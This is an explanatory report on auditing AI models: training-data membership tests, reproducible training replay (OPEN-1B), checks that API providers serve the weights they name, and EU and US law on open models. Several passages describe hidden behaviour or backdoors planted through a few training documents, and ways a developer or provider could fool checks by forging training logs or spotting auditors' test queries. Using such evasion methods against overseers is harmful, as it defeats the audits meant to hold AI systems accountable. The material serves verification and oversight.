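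A test this weak reveals little about a single medical record. Suppose it flags 20 per cent of the records a developer trained on and 5 per cent of the others. A hospital tests 10,000 records, of which the developer trained on 100. The test correctly flags 20 and wrongly flags 495, so a flagged record has only about a 4 per cent chance of having been in the training set.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference succeeds on large language models only when the tester combines evidence from several documents. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.6 means that texts from the training set score 0.36 standard deviations higher on average. That gap is too small to show whether a single text was used, but it can be detected across many texts. If a hospital compares 1,000 records that the developer used with 1,000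 that it did not, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, an eighth of the gap.

The hospital would need records that the developer could not have used but that otherwise resemble the ones it suspects were used. This condition is hard to meet, and Puerto and colleagues say that many apparent successes came from badly designed experiments in which the two groups of texts differed in some other way. If the comparison records were all newer, for example, the test might detect their age instead. A developer who had used only a few of the hospital's records would also be hard to catch, because the unused ones would dilute the difference.

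### Traits that a search would miss

Searching the data works only if the auditor can recognise what they are looking for. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which researchers instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers. Although this data contained no mention of cats, the second model sometimes acquired the obsession and even exclaimed "Purrfect!" in its answers.

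The cause is in dispute. The later paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, the effect may matter less for models that developers train in other ways. But in these experiments, an auditor with the full training set of numbers could have searched it for mentions of cats and found none. A record of which model produced the numbers and what its instructions were would have been more useful.

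This is mainly a problem for claim B, that the model has no hidden behaviour. Training data can help auditors check that claim when the behaviour comes from examples they can recognise, such as insecure code after an odd phrase. Even a few documents can matter, so auditors can't ignore examples just because they are rare.

Training on another model's output also complicates claim A. A developer could train a model entirely on text from an older model that had learned from hospital records. The new training set might contain no hospital records, yet its text could include some of what the older model had memorised. To cover this case, claim A would have to include the older model's training data.

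### Can published data settle claim A?

Published data make claim A much easier to disprove. A hospital can download the data and search for distinctive phrases from its patients' records without showing the records to the developer. If it finds a phrase that was never public, the claim is false, and others can check the finding. Proving the claim is harder and depends on how much the developer has published.

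| What outsiders have | What could disprove claim A | What a clean result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The model recites a distinctive record, or a hospital's records score unusually high as a group | Very little |
| Links to the data | A record at a link that still works | Nothing about dead links |
| Part of the data | A record in that part | Nothing about the rest |
| All the data | A record anywhere | Strong evidence for the claim, if the search was good |

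A good search has to cover the whole dataset. If 500 medical records were scattered through CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs, a random sample of 0.1 per cent would have about a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them. The search also has to allow for records that are scanned images, are in languages other than English or have had the names removed. Hong and colleagues concentrated on English text and acknowledge that their tools miss some kinds of personal information.

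Even a perfect search covers only the data the developer published. That data can therefore support claim A only if it is the full training set, and searching it can't show that nothing is missing.

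## Checking that the data, the model and the running service match

A developer could publish one set of training data and train the model on another, just as a programmer could publish harmless source code and distribute a program compiled from something else. In software, a reproducible build lets outsiders detect the substitution. They compile the published source code with the same compiler and settings, then compute a cryptographic hash of the result. If it matches the hash of the distributed program, they know the program came from that source code. Developers have to prepare for this check, because compilers often write the date or a folder name into a program, which changes the hash even when the source code is the same.

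A reproducible build does not show that a program is safe. If the published source code steals passwords, every copy compiled from it will too. A reproducible build also doesn't help people who use a program on someone else's server, because they have no file to hash. Both limits apply to AI models, for which even the basic check is difficult.

### Why repeated training gives different weights

Someone who followed the recipe of a fully open model exactly would probably still end up with slightly different weights, because computers round numbers. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits, and let a = 100, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4:

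```
(a + b) + c:   100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100
               100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100

a + (b + c):   0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8
               100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101
```

Real chips keep more digits, so their errors are much smaller. But training involves an enormous number of sums, and different chips add numbers in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training, may split a sum among thousands of parallel lanes, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Chips also differ in how often they round. To compute 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60, the three-digit computer might round the product to 5.61 and get 0.01, or round only at the end and get 0.0088.

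Most training software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine but not on a different type of chip. The differences can grow during training because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. An outsider who repeats a run and gets different weights therefore can't tell whether the developer used undisclosed data or a different chip.

### Checks that allow for rounding

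One solution is to accept small differences. Jia and Yaghini (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way for developers to prove that they had done the work of training a model, for instance when two companies both claim to own it. The developer keeps a log of checkpoints and of the data used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the update with the data in the log, and accepts it if the result is close enough to the next checkpoint:

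distance(next checkpoint, repeated update) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference that the verifier will attribute to rounding. Jia and Yaghini's analysis suggested that forging such a log would take at least as much work as training. But *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) points out that proving this formally would require solving open problems in learning theory. To save effort, the verifier also checks only some of the updates.

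A developer can exploit the tolerance too. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer could replace some data in the log with other data that produce almost the same updates. For example, if a batch of medical records and a batch of ordinary web pages would produce updates that differ by less than ε, a developer who trained on the records could log the web pages instead and pass the check. Proof-of-learning is therefore weak evidence for claim A, that the developer did not train the model on private medical records.

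Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In one of their methods, the developer commits to a random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training, in a way that the verifier can check. Another method relies on a model doing unusually well for a while on text it has just learned from. If a checkpoint doesn't do unusually well on the text that the developer says came just before it, the developer may not have used that text. In experiments, these methods caught many kinds of cheating, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

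The memorisation test works only on a text somebody has named, so it can't reveal a text the developer has kept out of the log. Donaghy and colleagues object that both kinds of proof give only probable answers, while a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making proof-of-learning practical for ever larger training runs as an unsolved problem.

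### OPEN-1B, a training run that anyone can replay

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model whose pretraining anyone can repeat exactly, one step at a time. It has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics in 80,957 steps. Gensyn published the weights, the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for auditing them. To make this work, Donaghy and colleagues had to make an auditor's ordinary computer produce exactly the same bits as a cluster of 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

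RepOps, a library of mathematical operations, adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip, even if another order would be faster. Where chips' capabilities differ, RepOps matches the least capable. Apple's GPUs, for example, treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in a sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many chips are used.

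The cluster consisted of six machines with eight GPUs each. At every step, each GPU calculated how its share of the text should change the weights, and the cluster added up the results. An auditor's computer works through the 48 shares one after another. It then combines the totals for the six machines in the same pairs as the cluster did:

((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6)

The auditor also needs the same text in the same order. In most training software, that order depends on the number of GPUs. Gensyn instead defined a single stream of text, cut into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, whose order depends only on the seed (42) and lists of the source files. The GPUs take turns, so with 48 of them, GPU 5 gets windows 5, 53, 101 and so on, while an auditor with one computer reads every window.

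At each training step, the cluster computed hashes of its data, weights and gradients (the calculated changes), and of the running averages that guide later updates. To check a step, the auditor repeats it from the same starting state and compares the hashes. The check fails if even one bit differs, so a dishonest developer has no margin of error to exploit. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and after each restart from an earlier checkpoint, Gensyn compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the first attempt.

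Donaghy and colleagues write that the whole run produces a single hash that "definitively proves" they trained the model as declared. This claim is too strong, because a developer could compute a hash from an invented record. People have to replay the steps to prove that the training happened as declared.

### The cost, and what a faithful replay leaves open

The run took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of training on the GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducibility made training take about five times as long as it would with optimised standard software. On six machines, the standard software processed 1,136,000 tokens a second and theirs processed 217,500. Those figures exclude hashing, which was on during the real run and took about six seconds per step. With hashing, their speed fell to 169,400 tokens a second, making the standard software nearly seven times as fast. The team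 expects to remove most of the hashing delay by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

To limit the expense, Gensyn used coarser 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and trained on a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 had used for OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B after pretraining. The gap is widest on trivia questions, where OPEN-1B scores 30.0 and OLMo 2 1B scores 50.1. OPEN-1B does better on a school science test, 36.2 to 26.1, but overall it is weak even for its size. A company planning to spend $100 million on a training run is unlikely to spend $500 million to let outsiders check it.

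Another weakness is that RepOps is "proprietary", as Donaghy and colleagues describe it. Auditors who run it without being able to inspect it have to trust that it does the arithmetic and doesn't simply return the expected hash. They could write their own version, since the paper describes the main rules, but that would take much more work than running Gensyn's program.

The audit covers only pretraining, and nearly every chatbot has had a lot of training after that. If somebody fine-tunes OPEN-1B and distributes the result, the published hashes can't be used to check what the fine-tuning added.

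A model trained faithfully on bad data also passes the audit. About two thirds of OPEN-1B's data comes from DCLM-Baseline, the web collection in which Xu and colleagues found many test questions. An auditor who replays the training steps will reproduce the effects of any test questions that Gensyn left in, and of any backdoor in the published documents. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't remove biases, but claim that it lets an auditor be certain which biases "may be present". This is true only in the sense that the auditor knows where any biases must have come from, because finding them still requires searching the data or testing the model.

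Replay fills the gap in the evidence for claim A. If auditors confirmed every step of OPEN-1B's pretraining, they would know that the published data was the data Gensyn used. A thorough search of that data for medical records would then cover everything the base model had learned from.

### Sharing the audit

Nobody is likely to replay the whole run alone. At the cluster's speed per GPU, a single H100 would need about 22 minutes for a typical step and 3.7 years for all of them, and most people have slower hardware. Gensyn therefore proposes that many volunteers check different steps.

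How well this works depends on how many steps the developer falsified. If auditors check a share *s* of the steps at random and *k* steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

| Share of steps checked | 1 false step | 5 false steps | 20 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.99% |

An auditor who checks a tenth of the training steps would probably catch a developer who used undisclosed data in twenty steps, but would have a nine-in-ten chance of missing one who used it in a single step. A single step could matter, because each step in the main part of the run covered 1,152 sequences of text, enough to hold several hundred planted documents, although one update might not be enough to teach the model the hidden behaviour.

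The volunteers would cover more steps by dividing them up than by choosing at random. If they made 80,957 random choices, as many as there are steps, they would still miss about 37 per cent of the steps because they would choose others more than once. They also have to trust one another's reports that a step passed, though anyone can check a reported failure by repeating that step. To check a step between two published checkpoints, an auditor presumably has to replay the steps since the earlier one, so it is more efficient to assign each volunteer a whole block of 100.

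### Whether a provider serves the weights it names

Many people use open-weight models through companies that run them on their own servers. These companies can save money by rounding the weights to lower precision or by sending some requests to a smaller model, and customers see only the text that comes back.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model from a particular provider, in the summer of 2024. They asked each one to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, ten times per fragment, and did the same with the weights that Meta had published. For the smaller models they added programming tasks and ordinary requests. They then counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same character, and combined the averages:

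difference = agreement within Meta's answers + agreement within the provider's answers − 2 × agreement between the two

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the difference close to zero. If the averages were 12, 12 and 9 characters, the difference would be 6. The researchers repeated the comparison with sets of answers that all came from Meta's weights, to learn how large a difference chance could produce.

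Testing an endpoint on any one set of tasks cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's and one each of Fireworks' and Replicate's. On the Wikipedia task, one of Perplexity's Llama models differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. The test flagged none of Together AI's four endpoints. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company.

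A failed test doesn't prove dishonesty. A provider might have a bug or use settings it considers harmless, though only two of the nine providers had disclosed any change that would affect the answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens, and some users got Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English questions.

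Resellers of closed models have a worse record. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that claim to give access to models such as GPT-5, and found them in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84 per cent right through the official service and about 37 per cent through the unofficial ones. They warn that a service that passes may change its model later. Since Google doesn't publish Gemini's weights, they could compare the resellers only with Google's own service, which nobody outside Google can check.

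### Why honest providers fail these tests

Providers often add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's text. This changes the answers without changing the weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added system prompts to correctly served models and found that Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged them 67 per cent of the time. A later method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), wrongly flagged them 53 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues' own test uses the model's choice of tool when several would do, such as Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo for sending an email, and gave false alarms in 7 per cent of cases.

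Even that test can raise false alarms over other honest changes. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried six methods, including these three, on a model served in nine legitimate ways. Every method gave too many false alarms for at least one of the nine, and three methods rejected the model every time its reasoning mode was off. Some of these changes affected the model's behaviour more than replacing it with a version that had coarser weights or no refusals. More testing didn't help, because a larger sample makes innocent differences easier to detect.

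Their solution is to list the permitted configurations as part of the claim, and to reject a service only if no single configuration on the list explains all the evidence. This kept false alarms within the 5 per cent limit in all 18 of their experimental settings and separated substitutes from the claimed model almost perfectly. It also fits Zhao's advice about precise claims, because "We serve this model" is hard to test unless the provider says which number format, reasoning mode and system prompts it may use.

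A provider could also cheat on only some requests. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends 10 per cent of them to a cheaper model. The auditor sends 200 requests, scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the published weights, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in charges, and the test caught the provider at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. Two older tests, recalibrated to allow for the same honest settings, never caught it. The new test also failed every time in one experiment, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model.

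A provider that recognises the auditor can undermine all these methods. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could detect well-known test questions, send those to the advertised model and send other users' queries to a cheaper one. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because a system prompt can instruct it to give another model's name.

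### Replaying an answer

Customers who have the published weights could check the answers they received, but asking their own copy the same question and comparing the answers isn't enough. In 100 attempts, Cai and colleagues never got exactly the same text from a commercial service as from their own machine, even with settings that always choose the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which one prompt, run 1,000 times on the same software with these settings, produced 80 different answers. The cause is again rounding, since a server adds numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is processing.

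Karvonen and colleagues get round this by checking each token separately. To choose a token, most software adds random noise to the model's score for every candidate and takes the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

If the provider and the customer use the same random seed, they add the same noise when choosing tokens. The customer feeds the finished answer into their own copy of the model and calculates which token should have been chosen at each position. The copy works from the provider's actual text at every position, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched, and most of the others had scored just below the expected token. Rounding the weights to 4 bits caused enough larger mismatches for the method to detect the change almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A model can process finished text three to five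 times as fast as it can write it, so checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it.

The checker needs the model's weights to do this, so open weights are a substantial advantage. Karvonen and colleagues mention that when Moonshot AI compared companies serving its Kimi K2 model, some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version in how they used tools. Moonshot AI could have made this comparison without publishing the weights, but publishing them allowed its customers to make it too.

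### Proof from the provider's machines

With special hardware, a provider can prove which weights it is using. Some recent Nvidia GPUs can run a model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the system that the machine's owner can't alter without being detected. The hardware produces a signed statement of what it has loaded, which a customer can compare with the hash of the published weights. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model this way with 64 requests at once, it processed about 3 per cent fewer tokens per second than without the protection. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. They also need to be able to inspect the software around the model, and the provider has to agree to the arrangement.

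Cryptographic proofs avoid relying on the manufacturer. The provider publishes a short commitment to the weights and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. In *Sable* (2026), one such scheme, the verifier checks early on that the weights used in the proof match the commitment, so a proof made with other weights fails before any computationally intensive checks. The main obstacle has been the time it takes to generate proofs. One system from 2024 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that, at one pass per token, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

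### Prompts, filters and tools

A service can run the published weights and behave differently from a downloaded copy. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the system prompt, the bank tells the model to recommend the bank's own loans. It also adds a filter that blocks any answer naming a competitor and a search tool that returns only the bank's web pages. The bank could truthfully say that it runs the published model, but a customer who tested the downloaded weights for fairness would learn little about the chatbot's advice.

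These additions also interfere with the checks. To replay an answer, the customer needs everything the model read, including the hidden system prompt and any search results. Without them, even an honest provider's tokens would seem wrong. Filters may also change what the model wrote before it reaches the customer. A trusted execution environment could cover the prompt and the filter if the provider ran them inside it, but customers would still have to see both to know what the signed statement applied to.

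### X's recommendation code

The social network X has published much of the code that chooses posts for its users, but outsiders can't see the running system. Its first release, in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, omitted important settings, model weights and the data, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In January 2026 X published a new version, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, PPC Land (2026) reports. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called this version "redacted" and complained that it gave people the false impression that they could use it for an audit.

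X answered part of this criticism on 13 August 2026, when it added its Phoenix model, its content filters and the working values of its ranking formula. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it. Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that the code has a standard open source licence.

Readers can now work out how the published formula would rank posts. Suppose a simplified version counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and copied links, with a weight of 40. If X predicts that a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking post A and no chance of copying its link, A scores 0.1. If post B has a 1 per cent chance of each, it scores 0.01 + 40 × 0.01 = 0.41 and ranks higher. But if X changed the 40 to 4 on its servers, B would score only 0.05 and fall below A, while the published code stayed the same. The Knight First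 Amendment Institute at Columbia University observed after the 2023 release that platforms often adjust these weights, so a published list goes out of date unless the company maintains it.

Musk seems to accept that publishing code is not enough. On 15 July 2026 he promised to release all of X's code and to invite outsiders to confirm that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) reports that ten days later X had not named any auditors or explained how they would work. Hutchinson adds in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The audit Musk described would be delegated, since only X can let people onto its servers, and auditors would have to repeat it as the system changed.

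### What it would take to prove claim C

Claim C is that a service runs the model its developer published. If the weights are public, outsiders can often find strong evidence against this claim for a few dollars, provided they allow for legitimate differences in settings. Supporting the claim is harder, because finding no mismatch tells an auditor only about the requests they sent, and the provider could have recognised those requests and treated them specially. Outsiders can't prove the claim for every customer without the provider's help.

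A provider that wanted to be checked could publish its number format and system prompt, let customers choose the random seed, and give them a record of anything else the model read. Customers could then replay answers they had already received to ordinary questions, which the provider could not have recognised as tests. If the provider had used another model for 1 per cent of its answers, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Replaying the sample would probably reveal the substitution if the answers were long enough. Few customers could run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves, but they could give their records to a university or rival provider that can.

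## What the law asks of models that claim to be open

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks, and exempts the developers of some open-source ones from part of the required documentation. This gives companies a reason to want the label even if they don't care what programmers mean by it. The exemption also forced EU officials to decide which models count as open, and their answer differs from the Open Source Initiative's.

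### Duties and exemptions under the AI Act

The Act's duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and releases it under its own name. Putting the weights on a public site for people in the EU to download counts as a release. The table combines the current law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, with explanations from the Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Who receives the result | Open source model | Open source model with systemic risk |
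|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation | EU and national authorities, on request | Exempt | Required |
| Information on the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build it into their products | Exempt | Required |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | The Act doesn't require publication | Required | Required |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Required | Required |
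| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | The authorities | Exempt | Required |

A model has systemic risk if it is about as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate a model that took fewer. The provider then has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duty to prevent theft is a poor fit for open models because anyone may download their weights.

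At the other end of the scale, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

For the largest Olmicro model this gives 6 × 2.7 billion × 5.27 trillion, or about 8.5 × 10²², so one of the most open models available is probably too small for these rules to apply. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights at a time and would pass 10²⁵ after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly three times what Olmicro processed. If Moonshot AI trained it on more than that, as seems likely for a model of its size, it could not qualify for the exemption under any licence. The exemption therefore matters mainly for models whose training compute falls between these two.

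Most people who adapt an open model take on no legal duties by doing so. Under the Commission's interpretation, they become providers only if their changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A company that trained a model on another 200 billion tokens, after pretraining on 5 trillion, would use about 4 per cent of the original computing. That is easily enough to plant a hidden behaviour, and the company would not have to document the change.

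### Which releases qualify

To claim the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and usage. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that usage information includes at least the model's types of input and output, its capabilities and limitations, and what people need to build it into a system. The provider doesn't have to publish the training code or training data.

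The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the guidelines, a licence fails if it

- limits the model to research or non-commercial use;
- forbids people to pass the model on;
- requires large companies to get a further licence once they exceed a certain number of users;
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The provider can't charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets this broadly. A model fails this condition if it is available only on the provider's website and people have to view paid advertisements there. It also fails if people have to provide personal data, unless the provider collects the data purely for security. The provider may sell optional support and may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms.

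The guidelines are less clear about safety. One paragraph rules out any restriction on use beyond those on credit and sharing. Another lets developers forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups of users. The second paragraph is presumably an exception to the first. A developer who relies on that exception takes some risk, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

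### Whether open release makes a model transparent

The Act's recitals, the paragraphs before the legal text that give its reasons, offer two grounds for the exemption. One is that open source models help research and the European economy. The other is an argument about transparency:

1. Publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information under an open source licence makes it transparent.
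2. A transparent model needs less compulsory documentation.

The drafters evidently meant the first premise. One recital says that such models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness", and the European Commission's *Recital 104* calls the model "transparent".

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who run the European index of open models, objected in 2024 that a developer could qualify for the exemption with a licence and a set of weights while disclosing very little. The consultancy inno3 makes a similar point in *Open Source and AI*, calling the Act's definition "minimalist" because it guarantees neither access to training data nor a practical chance of replicating the model.

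Comparing the information the Act waives with what an open release provides shows how far they are right:

| Information the exemption waives | Can outsiders get it from a qualifying release? |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number of weights | Yes |
| Types of input and output, tools needed to run the model | Yes |
| Abilities and limitations | An outline, and they can run their own tests |
| Results of the developer's tests | No |
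| How the developer trained the model | No |
| Where the data came from and how the developer selected them | Only what the public summary covers |
| Computing power and energy used | No |

Open weights let people inspect a model, but most of the information that the Act exempts open developers from disclosing is about how they made and tested it, which nobody can work out from the weights. The first premise is therefore false for most open-weight models. The Commission partly concedes this in its guidelines. It writes that an open source release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data used for training", and gives this as the reason why open developers must still publish a summary of that data and have a copyright policy. The same reasoning would apply to the training process and the energy used, but the Act waives those disclosures.

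The public summary is a modest substitute. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the Commission issued a template for it on 24 July 2025. The template has large companies list the top tenth of the websites they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A novelist might learn from this list that a developer had scraped a site hosting pirated books. But someone checking a developer's claim that it did not train its model on private medical records can't search the summary for a patient's record.

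The second premise is more plausible. If a developer has already published its data, code and test results, making it compile the same facts for an official would achieve little. For an ordinary open-weight model, though, the published weights can't replace the technical documentation, which would help the authorities conduct a delegated audit. The authorities must keep that documentation confidential, so the public loses nothing when the Act waives it.

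Other arguments support the exemption better than transparency does. Documentation costs money, and a university or small company that gives a model away earns nothing from it. Companies can test the model itself before building on it, while customers of a closed service can test only through queries. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can download it without asking. The exemption is also narrow. It excludes the models likely to be most dangerous and keeps the two duties that matter most to authors and artists. These are good reasons to spare small developers some paperwork, but they are weaker for a large company that publishes one model's weights and keeps records of its training anyway.

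### One model under the EU test and the OSAID

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shows how the EU test differs from the OSAID, the Open Source Initiative's definition.

| | EU exemption | OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, published under Apache 2.0 | Passes | Passes |
| Architecture, published | Passes | Required as part of the code |
| Usage information, in the model card | Probably passes | Not a separate requirement |
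| Training and data-processing code, not published | Not required | Fails |
| Detailed description of the training data, apparently not published | Not required | Fails |
| Free of charge | Passes | Not required |

The remaining question is systemic risk. OpenAI's model card gives the training time as 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so if every chip had run at that speed the whole time, the total would be

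2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴

Training gpt-oss-120b would fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations even if the chips ran at full speed, which they rarely do. However, the Commission also counts the computing a developer uses to generate private training data, and OpenAI hasn't said how much it used for that. With that uncertainty, gpt-oss-120b appears to count as open source for the exemption, though not under the OSAID.

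OpenAI still has to publish a summary of the model's training content, but that summary would not be detailed enough to count as the data information that the OSAID requires. So Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's criticism holds in this case, because OpenAI could qualify while withholding almost everything about how it made the model.

The EU test is stricter than the OSAID in some ways and looser in others. A developer who published all its data and code but charged for the download could meet the OSAID and lose the EU exemption. Banning the use of a model for building weapons might not affect the exemption, but it would fail the OSAID, which allows no restrictions on use.

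### What has applied since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, so it does not get the extra two years. The Commission could not penalise providers during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

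The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the first choice and formal powers as a fallback. The AI Office soon used one of those powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions.

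A company that wrongly claims the exemption could now be fined, but only if someone detects the false claim. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Reading a licence is quick, but checking whether a training summary is true would require access to the data and, to convince a sceptic, something like the replay that Gensyn made possible for OPEN-1B.

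The Digital Omnibus, a law simplifying the AI Act, did not change the exemption. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) skip from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving out both the exemption in Article 53 and the duties for systemic risk in Article 55. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 also shows no changes to Article 53. The Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, which will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

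It also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to a recital that mentions open source releases, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the system. With an open source release, the developer can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded.

### State laws that ignore openness

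California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model of this size, and inform the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

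Neither law exempts open models. A company that publishes the weights of a very large model has the same duties as one that sells access to it, so calling the model open does not reduce those duties. Both laws still spare most of the developers the EU exemption is meant to help, because they apply only to developers of very large models, which few universities or small companies could afford to train. If the purpose is to protect small developers from paperwork, a size threshold does this more directly than a test of licences.

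Complying with the state laws wouldn't make a model open, however. They require companies to disclose how they manage extreme risks, but neither requires them to release the weights or the training data. SB 53 does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can be penalized for lying in its safety framework. That makes the framework more credible than a blog post, but outsiders still have no way to test it. Claim A falls outside both laws, since training a model on private medical records isn't among the catastrophic risks they cover.

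### The American dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the debate in Washington was over whether to restrict open-weight models at all. The Trump administration had considered banning or limiting them (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*), and much of the concern was about Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies organised by Nvidia published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", opposing "premature restrictions". They warned that such rules could weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

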